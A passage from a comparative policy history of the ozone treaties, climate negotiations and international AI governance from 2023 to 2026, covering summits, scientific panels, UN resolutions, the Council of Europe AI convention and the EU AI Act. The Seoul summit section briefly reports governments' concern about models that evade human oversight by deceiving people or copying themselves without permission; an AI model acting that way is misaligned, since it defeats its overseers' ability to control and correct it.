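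Both sides also presented good technical arguments at the last meeting, in January 1985. The American expert said the European ceiling was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. By then countries would have to cut uses that were harder to replace than spray cans. He also warned that ozone might not decline in proportion to chlorine, and that past a critical point the loss could be sudden and impossible to reverse quickly. The EEC expert replied that a ban on one use would let all the others grow, so total emissions would rise again, whereas a ceiling would cover every use.

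Each side had identified a real weakness in the other's plan. A rule limiting actual production and consumption of CFCs for all uses would have fixed both weaknesses, but it would have required real cuts on both sides of the Atlantic, which neither side had yet offered.

### What the Vienna Convention required

On 22 March 1985, after five days of talks among 36 states, delegates adopted UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). The parties promised to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment from damage to the ozone layer, and to cooperate on research, exchange information and report on their actions. A regular conference of the parties would oversee the convention and could adopt protocols.

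They did not promise to reduce CFCs by any amount. They had to adopt laws only if an activity was found to be harmful, and each would act according to its own means and capabilities. At the January 1984 meeting, one expert had already interpreted the same words to mean that a government satisfied with its existing measures need do nothing more. Negotiators had also removed a specific reference to CFCs from the preamble.

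The delegates still disagreed, but the same day they passed a separate resolution on CFCs that proved more important for what followed. It asked UNEP to reconvene a working group to write a protocol controlling production, emissions and use, and authorized a conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987". It also asked countries to hold a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls.

### The Montreal Protocol

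The workshop took place in 1986. Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in Geneva that December, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), and delegates met twice more by the end of April. Representatives of 55 states and the EEC met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987 and adopted the protocol on the last day. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists the observers, including Greenpeace, an American alliance of companies that made or used CFCs, and the US Air Force.

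The text, which Britain published as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that fire extinguishers use. For the CFCs, each country would take its 1986 level as a baseline and do the following:

1. From July 1989, keep consumption at or below the baseline.
2. From July 1993, keep it at or below 80 percent.
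3. From July 1998, keep it at or below 50 percent, unless a large majority of the parties decided otherwise.

Similar limits applied to production, with a small allowance for supplying developing countries and for moving production between parties. Countries had to freeze halons from 1992 but not cut them.

The protocol resolved the old dispute by limiting total quantities. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so each country could decide whether to cut CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators or foam. The limits applied to the five CFCs as a group, with each chemical weighted by the harm it did. CFC-113 counted for 0.8 of CFC-11, so a country that gave up 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 could use one more tonne of CFC-11. Because the baseline was actual output in 1986, European companies could not count unused capacity. The Americans also gave something up, since the formula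 gave no credit for their 1978 ban. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory complained in a report for the US Secretary of Energy that other countries might meet the early cuts by restricting aerosols, which the United States could no longer do.

A treaty on CFCs also had to deal with countries that might stay out and take over the business. Within a year of entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, exports to those countries would no longer reduce the exporter's consumption figure, so 100 tonnes sold to an outsider would count against the exporting country's limit as if they had been used at home. The parties also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those from outsiders. A country that obeyed the limits without joining could escape the import bans, which gave outsiders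 a reason to cut emissions even if they did not ratify.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the limits by ten years, as long as they stayed under that amount. Other parties promised to help them get substitutes and technology, but the original protocol included no fund to pay for this. A clause for plants in national plans before 1987 also allowed the Soviet Union to count factories it had already begun to build.

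Negotiators expected to revise the treaty's limits. The parties would assess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using expert panels' reviews of the science, technology and economics. After each assessment, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals could tighten the limits. The decision would bind every party, including those that had voted against it, without new ratification.

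Checking was much weaker. Countries would report their own figures each year, with no inspections, and the parties put off deciding how to treat countries that broke the rules until their first meeting. The 50 percent cut was also modest. It would have slowed the accumulation of chlorine without stopping it, and in 1990 the parties replaced the cut with a complete phase-out of the listed CFCs by 2000.

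The protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it by then. Otherwise it would wait until they had. The EEC and seven of its members ratified together on 16 December 1988, and the protocol took effect on schedule.

### Why states agreed in 1987 and not in 1985

The best-known explanation is the ozone hole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) gives the loss as 40 percent, but mistakenly places it over the Arctic. The loss was far greater than the committee's models had predicted for any part of the twentieth century.

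The discovery of the ozone hole came eight weeks after the Vienna conference, so it cannot explain the convention or the mandate for a protocol. It could have made governments more willing to accept cuts, but they did not yet know what had caused the hole. UNEP's paper for the 1986 workshop still described the danger from CFCs as "theoretical but serious". Scientists flew through the hole in August and September 1987 and published their first strong evidence that chlorine was the cause two weeks after the protocol was adopted. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole had little effect on the bargaining because its cause was still unknown. He knew the talks well, but his account gives more of the credit to diplomats like himself. Delegates could have worried about the hole without citing it, and a loss that large probably made some difference to the ministers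 who instructed them.

American pressure fits the dates better, but only if it means a change in what Washington wanted. The United States had called for international controls since at least 1980 and still left Vienna without any. In late 1986 it stopped concentrating on aerosols and proposed a freeze on the main CFCs followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, which would cost American companies money. Washington also had a domestic deadline, because an environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984 and won a timetable for deciding on new rules. Some members of Congress wanted to restrict imports from countries that did not act, so European governments had reason to fear American trade measures if the talks failed.

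American companies changed their position at about the same time. In September 1986 the main industry alliance said it would accept international limits, and DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to profit from the replacements, an advantage that governments may not have with AI. The announcements came three months before the formal talks, early enough to help. But the companies were probably responding to regulation as well as making it easier, because American producers preferred worldwide limits to a law that applied only to them. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after the protocol was signed. In 1987 substitutes for spray cans had been on sale for years, but those for refrigeration were not yet available.

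The earlier negotiations also made the last stage shorter. By January 1985 the working group had written a draft protocol and knew where the two sides disagreed. Delegates were already discussing a "fifth revised draft" at their second meeting in early 1987, and many of the same countries had taken part since 1982. The coordinating committee's research had given them common figures to argue about. This explains how they could finish in nine months, but not why they accepted limits in 1987 that they had refused two years before. The change in the American proposal and the industry's new position better explain that, and the ozone hole probably made both easier to defend in public.

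### March 1980 and March 1988

The two possible end points for the ozone case are eight years apart, and the choice between them changes the comparison with AI. If the three years start with the World Plan of Action, they end on 9 March 1980. By then, a meeting of designated experts had declared CFCs a matter of concern, and a standing committee was reporting on the science. The United States had phased out most aerosol uses, a few other countries were doing the same, and EEC ministers had agreed on a smaller cut. No draft treaty existed, and governments had not instructed anyone to write one. They had set no international limit beyond the EEC's plans, which became binding 17 days later. UNEP first recommended reducing CFCs in April.

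By 22 March 1988, three years after adopting the Vienna Convention, governments had also adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for a freeze and percentage cuts. Thirty-one states and the EEC had signed the protocol, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European producers, but China and India had not. No state had ratified it, and neither treaty was in force. The first ratification of the protocol came on 31 March. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to ECOLEX's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), and countries did not have to start the freeze until July 1989.

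## Climate change, 1988 to 1991: a scientific panel and a negotiation

Climate diplomats had a recent success to copy in the Montreal Protocol, which was less than fifteen months old when the General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53 on 6 December 1988. Many governments expected to proceed in the same way, with a framework convention first and a protocol later. They set up the institutions quickly. A scientific panel was already meeting when the three-year window opened, a negotiating committee began work a little over two years later, and delegates adopted a treaty five months after the window closed. Governments did not adopt binding limits on emissions until 1997, and the limits did not become law until 2005.

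### Toronto and the 20 percent target

The first World Climate Conference, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) held in Geneva in February 1979, led to a program of coordinated research. The 1985 meeting at Villach had more effect on policy. Scientists there added up the effects of all the greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide, and concluded that by the 2030s the combined effect could equal a doubling of carbon dioxide, much sooner than most earlier estimates. The next year WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions appointed a small group of scientists to advise on the problem.

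More than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto in late June 1988 for the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988). They warned that the consequences of altering the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war". They urged governments and industry to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 percent from the 1988 level by 2005, half through energy efficiency and conservation and half through changes in energy supply. That was only a first step, since they estimated that stabilizing atmospheric carbon dioxide would take a cut of more than 50 percent. They also wanted a framework convention ready for governments to consider in 1992, and a fund partly financed by a levy on fossil fuels in rich countries.

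Environmental groups quoted the 20 percent target for years afterwards, but no government had accepted it. The participants could only make recommendations, and they set a single figure for the whole world. They wrote that industrialized nations should "lead the way" but did not propose how much each country would cut, and most of the later negotiation was about that question.

### A panel under government control

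Governments were already planning the IPCC when the Toronto conference met. A week earlier, also in Toronto, G7 leaders had encouraged the creation of an intergovernmental climate panel under UNEP and WMO. The two agencies set up the panel in 1988, and it first met in Geneva that November. The General Assembly endorsed it a month later.

An independent panel of scientists would have been simpler, and the existing advisory group could have grown into one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes the decision against this largely to the Reagan administration, which feared that independent scientists would issue further strong statements like the one from Toronto. The administration and some other governments were also wary of leaving the work to WMO or another UN body. They preferred a panel of representatives appointed by each government.

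The political scientist Peter Haas, as summarized by Hannah Hughes, saw the IPCC as an attempt by governments to gain control over the scientists and the diplomatic process. Notes on the climate literature for the foundation Open Philanthropy likewise say it was meant to "reassert governmental control". Governments probably did have this motive, but the design also helped people who wanted action, because a government that has approved a scientific finding cannot easily dismiss it later in a negotiation.

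An IPCC report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Governments agree on its scope, elect the scientists who will lead the work and nominate authors. The InterAcademy Partnership, an association of science academies, gives the number of participating governments as 194.
2. The authors assess published research and write the chapters. They revise their drafts after other experts and governments have commented.
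3. Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, and approve it by consensus. The authors can object to any wording that contradicts their chapters.
4. Governments accept the full report without editing it.

Scientists wrote the IPCC's reports and governments approved them from the start, though the panel made these rules more formal after its first report. Governments ask for reports every five to seven years that inform policy without recommending any particular policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The panel's original task was wider, and one of its first three working groups, chaired by an American official, studied possible responses to climate change. The General Assembly had also asked the panel for elements of a possible convention, so the same body was assessing the science and helping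 to prepare for negotiations.

The panel started quickly partly because governments had to give up little to create it. None had to change how it produced energy, and each kept some control over what the scientists would tell the public.

### Noordwijk and the missing date

Resolution 43/53 began as a proposal from Malta, which wanted the Assembly to treat the climate as part of the "common heritage of mankind". Lawyers had used that phrase for the deep seabed, which no state may claim. Governments changed "heritage" to "concern", a weaker idea that left them free to decide how to use their own coal and oil.

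In March 1989, twenty-four heads of state or government, or their representatives, endorsed a declaration at The Hague proposing a new international authority that could act without unanimous agreement. Few other governments took up the idea. In July the G7 leaders agreed that a framework convention was urgently needed and that protocols with specific commitments could follow.

Ministers first seriously debated numerical emissions targets at Noordwijk in the Netherlands on 6 and 7 November 1989. The Dutch hosts and several other European governments wanted industrialized countries to stabilize their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000. The United States opposed a fixed date, with support from Japan and the Soviet Union. The *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climatic Change* (1989) records both positions. Industrialized nations agreed to stabilize emissions "as soon as possible",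 and the year 2000 appears only as "the view of many industrialized nations". The ministers asked the IPCC to study the Toronto target along with other options. They called for a convention by 1991 if possible, and by 1992 at the latest.

The same day, the White House (1989) announced the result as an American agreement to stabilization "as soon as possible", without giving a year. Both sides could be satisfied with the Noordwijk result because nobody could show that a country had broken a commitment with no deadline.

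In December the General Assembly supported a request for the heads of UNEP and WMO to begin preparing for negotiations, which would start as soon as possible after the IPCC's first report.

### The first report and the mandate

The IPCC completed that report at Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, 21 months after its first meeting. Its scientists were certain that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that this would warm the Earth's surface. They expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade during the next century, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C, if emissions continued to grow as before. To hold carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration, the world would have to immediately cut human emissions by more than 60 percent.

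The panel's scientists were much less sure that human-caused warming had begun to show. The Earth had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century, which roughly matched the climate models but was also about the size of natural variation. They did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Ozone experts had faced the same difficulty in 1980. Governments still agreed in 1990 to start writing a treaty, although those that disliked emission targets kept citing the uncertainty.

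Ministers discussed the report at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva that autumn and again set no common target, though some governments adopted their own. In October the European Community agreed to return its total carbon dioxide emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, and Germany planned to cut its emissions by about a quarter by 2005. These were political pledges that no treaty made binding.

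On 21 December 1990 the General Assembly adopted resolution 45/212 without a vote. It set up the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, open to every UN member, to negotiate an "effective framework convention on climate change, containing appropriate commitments". The Assembly wanted the text finished before a UN conference on environment and development in June 1992, so that leaders could sign it there.

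The Assembly had taken the negotiation away from UNEP and WMO, which had been preparing to run it. Developing countries preferred a body under the Assembly, where each had a vote and together they had a majority. They had so far played a limited part in the IPCC, as the Assembly had noted with concern a year earlier. In the new resolution, the Assembly set up a voluntary fund to help them attend the talks and invited governments to contribute.

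The word "appropriate" allowed governments to agree without a vote. European governments could expect commitments with dates, and the United States could answer that no such commitments were appropriate yet. The UN's atomic energy resolution of January 1946 had won broad support in a similar way, by leaving the order of disarmament and inspection open. Unlike that resolution, the climate mandate had a deadline, which put pressure on governments to settle the question before their leaders met in public.

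### What existed in December 1991

The committee held its first session near Washington from 4 to 14 February 1991. Delegates spent much of the session on organization and divided the work between two groups, one on commitments and one on institutions and legal arrangements. They met again in Geneva in June and in Nairobi in September, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

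The three-year window closed on 6 December, three days before the fourth session. By then, governments had accepted a scientific assessment from a standing panel, and the key states were all taking part in a negotiation with a deadline. Delegates were working from compilations of rival proposals, which they combined into a single document only at the December session. That document was still full of bracketed alternatives. On 19 December the General Assembly urged the committee to finish on time.

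The unsettled issue, as at Noordwijk, was whether the treaty should set specific targets and dates for carbon dioxide. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history of the treaty, compares the two sides' positions to the ozone agreements. American negotiators wanted general duties without numbers, as in the Vienna Convention, while European governments wanted targets and dates, closer to the Montreal Protocol. The United States had pressed for stricter CFC rules in the 1980s, but it rejected any targets and timetables for carbon dioxide, largely because of their expected cost to the economy. It favored "no regrets" policies, which would be worth having even if the climate changed less than scientists feared.

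Participants from more than 150 states also disagreed on other matters, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN talks. Developing countries wanted rich countries to cut emissions first and to pay for cleaner technology in poorer ones. Small island states, the most directly threatened by rising seas, wanted deep cuts, which oil exporters resisted. In June 1991 Japan proposed a compromise in which each country would pledge its own measures and others would review them. Many delegates thought this too weak, but governments adopted a version of it in the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets and review their collective progress every five years.

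### How the wording was settled

By the end of February 1992 the committee had used most of its time and still had no agreed text on emissions. Its chairman, the French diplomat Jean Ripert, wrote a compromise draft in April. British and American officials worked out much of the crucial wording that spring. President Bush had not committed himself to attending the June conference in Rio de Janeiro, and other governments understood that he would stay away if the treaty contained a binding target.

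The negotiators solved the problem by dividing the target between two paragraphs. In the first, industrialized countries accept a duty to adopt policies that limit their emissions, and they recognize that returning to "earlier levels", which the paragraph does not define, by the end of the decade would help. The second requires them to report on their policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but gives no date. A European minister could read the two together as a goal of 1990 emissions by 2000, while an American lawyer could point out that the only duties were to have policies and to report on them.

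The committee adopted the text in New York on 9 May 1992. Its general objective is to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but governments did not specify that level. All parties must compile figures on their emissions and cooperate on research. The richest countries must help pay for developing countries' reports and some of their measures. By the end of the Rio conference on 14 June, 154 states and the European Economic Community had signed. The United States ratified that October, and the convention entered into force on 21 March 1994.

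These duties were more definite than those in the Vienna Convention. Countries had to publish figures that others could compare with the 1990 level. The negotiators also kept the dispute from lapsing by requiring the parties to review at their first conference whether the commitments were adequate.

### Kyoto, and the delay before limits

At their first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, the parties decided that the commitments were inadequate. They agreed to negotiate limits for industrialized countries for the years after 2000 and to ask for no new commitments from developing countries. They adopted the resulting Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Industrialized countries promised to bring their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. Each had its own target, including cuts of 7 percent for the United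 States and 8 percent for the European Community.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997 the Senate had resolved, 95 to 0, that the country should not join an agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. It could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so after it refused, the protocol could hardly take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February. It now has 192 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The American Institute of Physics, in its history of climate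 science, calls the outcome "wholly insufficient" and attributes this partly to developing countries' refusal to take part, although most of them did join, with no limits on their emissions.

| Step | Date | Time since resolution 43/53 |
|---|---|---|
| First IPCC session | November 1988 | a month before |
| First IPCC report | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Negotiating mandate | December 1990 | 2 years |
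| Climate convention adopted | May 1992 | 3 years 5 months |
| Convention in force | March 1994 | 5 years 3 months |
| Kyoto Protocol adopted | December 1997 | 9 years |
| Protocol in force | February 2005 | 16 years 2 months |
| Period of the first limits begins | January 2008 | 19 years |

Ozone diplomacy had the opposite pattern. Governments took more than four years after the World Plan of Action to start work on a treaty, but they agreed on CFC cuts two and a half years after adopting the Vienna Convention. On climate they had a negotiating mandate in two years, then took more than five and a half years to get from the convention to a protocol. In December 1991, the speed with which governments had set up climate institutions would have wrongly suggested that climate limits would come sooner than the ozone limits had. A government can easily agree to a panel or a committee even if it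 has no intention of accepting limits. These two cases show that a fast start is poor evidence about when limits will come, though they are too few to show that fast institutions slow down later bargaining.

### The American withdrawal and the IPCC's deadlock

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the IPCC and the climate convention, which the United States had helped to write (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, replied that the United States had been "instrumental in creating" the convention (UN Climate Change, *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy*, 2026).

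The UN received formal notice of the US withdrawal from the climate convention on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Withdrawal takes a year, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027. No country has left the convention before, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). Leaving the IPCC requires no such notice, because governments take part by sending delegates and money. AFP's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* (2025) reported that American envoys had already skipped an IPCC session in China in early 2025.

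The governments that remain in the panel also disagree about its work. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three main reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for a later schedule. The governments could not agree on a budget either. The control that persuaded governments to accept the panel in 1988 also lets a small group of them hold up its work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had approved money for 2027 at a later online session and put off the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March.

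## Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026: many forums and few duties

Three years after the Bletchley Declaration, governments have not asked anyone to write a treaty on general-purpose AI. For climate change, the General Assembly's members gave a committee that task two years after the Assembly first called for action. On AI, governments have held four summits, backed two scientific assessments and started an annual UN dialogue, and a group of mostly European states has written a treaty on AI and human rights. The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI with each other.

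| Date | Agreement | Who joined | United States | China | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | UN members, without a vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | UN members, without a vote | Yes | Yes | No |
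| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Nine countries and the EU on the first day, others later | Signed | No | Yes, once in force |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | UN members, without a vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | The two countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No |
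| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN members, without a vote | Did not oppose | Yes | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organizations | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Washington understandings | The two countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2026 | More talks on autonomous weapons | 128 countries | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI | The two countries, according to Washington | Yes | Not confirmed | No |

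### Four summits

Britain organized the Bletchley meeting as the first of a series. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and several leading AI companies went a little further than the declaration by agreeing that governments should take part in testing the most advanced models before and after release. China had joined the declaration the day before but did not join this agreement.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration on the first day. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement. They were worried about models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model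 would pose a severe risk unless its developer added safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The United States signed both texts and China signed neither.

The summits came closest to setting a measurable limit in Seoul, where ministers promised to work on proposals for thresholds. A threshold with a duty attached would be such a limit, but the ministers did not set one, and the statement from the French summit nine months later contains no thresholds.

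Companies accepted more than governments did. At Seoul, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the governments that welcomed the promises took on no duty to enforce them.

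The other lasting product of the Seoul summit was a network of government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries, including the United States but not China, launched it with the EU in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. In December 2025 the network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, replaced "safety" in its name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science.

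France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It mainly covers access to the technology, its effects on work and its energy use, and barely covers catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. J. D. Vance, the US Vice President, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

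At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China endorsed the same declaration for the first time since Bletchley. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations joined them. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns sharing AI's economic benefits, skills and resources more widely, which probably made it easy for both countries to accept. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

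Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is to host the 2028 summit. The series has no charter or permanent secretariat, so each host largely decides what the meeting is about. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit. Later hosts have no obligation to return to unfinished tasks such as the Seoul thresholds.

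### Two scientific assessments

Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of what researchers knew about the most advanced AI. He published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 and a second full report in February 2026.

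The writers cover what general-purpose AI can do, the risks from misuse, malfunction and wider social effects, and the technical methods for reducing them. They do not recommend policies. The governments' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include, so they can work much faster than the IPCC, whose summaries governments must approve. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings as its own, and a negotiator who dislikes them is free to ignore them.

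The arrangement also depends on voluntary support. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and no treaty or UN resolution requires anyone to continue the arrangement. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States, which had backed the first report, had declined to back the second.

The second assessment comes from the UN, whose General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Assembly asked them for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and limited the panel to non-military AI.

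The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. China voted in favor. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese, because its members do not represent their governments.

The panel's first report was due at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, about five months after the members' appointment. A group of 40 people who had never worked together could hardly have prepared an assessment on the scale of the IPCC's in that time, but they could build on Bengio's report, which already covered much of the research on risk. The UN panel's advantage is its mandate, because every UN member had a say in creating the panel and can attend the meeting that receives its reports.

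### The United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. Members agreed to promote safe and trustworthy AI for development and called on states not to use AI systems that could not operate in line with international human rights law. On 1 July they adopted a Chinese resolution, also sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. Both resolutions passed without a vote. They are not binding and do not apply to military AI. In 2024 the two governments could therefore support each other's texts at the UN, at least on subjects that required few concessions.

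That September an advisory body that Guterres had appointed published *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one at that stage. They thought states might need one later if the risks became more serious. Instead, they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and several smaller schemes for standards, training and funding.

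World leaders took up the first two of these proposals in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted on 22 September 2024 with the wider Pact for the Future. The Compact covers digital policy in general, from internet access to data, and one of its five objectives concerns AI. Guterres's description of it as a universal agreement on AI governance is accurate in that any member could have objected and it passed without a vote. But the Compact is not a treaty, and members agreed only to set up a panel and a dialogue, with no rules for the companies that build AI models or the states that host them.

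Governments then took eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work, which they set out in the August 2025 resolution that created the panel. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments and other interested groups. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, and whether countries' rules can work together. The first session was in Geneva in July 2026, alongside an existing UN conference on AI, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

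The Dialogue has no authority to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly set it up so that governments could discuss cooperation and share their experience. The only document each session must produce is a summary by its two chairs, which delegates do not vote on or sign. The chairs are also to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact in 2027. This is the only part of the resolution where governments might have to agree on wording, and the result would only inform a review of a non-binding text. The Assembly gave its climate committee a much stronger mandate in 1990.

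The Assembly is free to change the Dialogue's task. Members could use the 2027 review to ask for a draft agreement, and by then they would have two years of discussion to build on. But the United States has moved away from the UN process since it accepted the Compact in 2024. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, by contrast, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

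### A treaty on human rights and a European law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty of this period devoted to AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra, San Marino and the EU signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiation and has not signed.

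Before the Bletchley summit, the Council's members had given a committee the job of drafting the treaty. The negotiators were concerned mainly with uses of AI that harm individuals, such as unfair decisions by public authorities. Eleven countries from outside the Council, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, took part in the talks. The convention went through its final stages during these three years, but governments did not write it in response to the danger they described at Bletchley.

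Countries that ratify must make sure that AI systems respect human rights at every stage from design to retirement. They must, among other things:

1. require suitable transparency and oversight, so that people can, for example, find out when they are dealing with an AI system;
2. give people a way to complain and obtain a remedy when a system seriously affects their rights;
3. assess the risks of AI systems and take steps to reduce them, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban;
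4. report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

The treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet in use is mostly exempt. Public authorities and the companies that act for them must follow the treaty's principles, but for other private companies a government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The companies that train the most powerful models are mostly among these other companies. A government could probably meet much of what the treaty requires with its existing laws, as governments could under the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

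The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the ceremony in Vilnius, none had. The Biden administration signed for the United States in its last months, but the country has no duty to carry out the treaty's terms until it ratifies.

The EU has gone much further with its own members. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses, including some forms of social scoring. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If a company uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

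This is a measurable threshold in binding law, of the kind ministers had discussed in Seoul. Companies can still train models of any size if they follow the rules, so it is not a cap. The 27 countries that adopted it did so for their own market. It resembles the European decision of 1980 on CFCs, but the EEC included several of the main CFC producers. Most of the companies that train the largest AI models are American or Chinese, and they come under the EU law only when they sell in Europe.

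### Autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on AI are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. They began in Geneva in 2014, nine years before the Bletchley summit, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. The talks address a different problem from the risks of general-purpose models, since a fairly simple program could run an autonomous weapon, and a general-purpose model could be dangerous without ever leaving a company's servers.

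The talks had an instruction to work on a text, which general-purpose AI lacks. In November 2023, about two weeks after Bletchley, the parties told a group of government experts to prepare the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was to finish in time for a review conference in November 2026. Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

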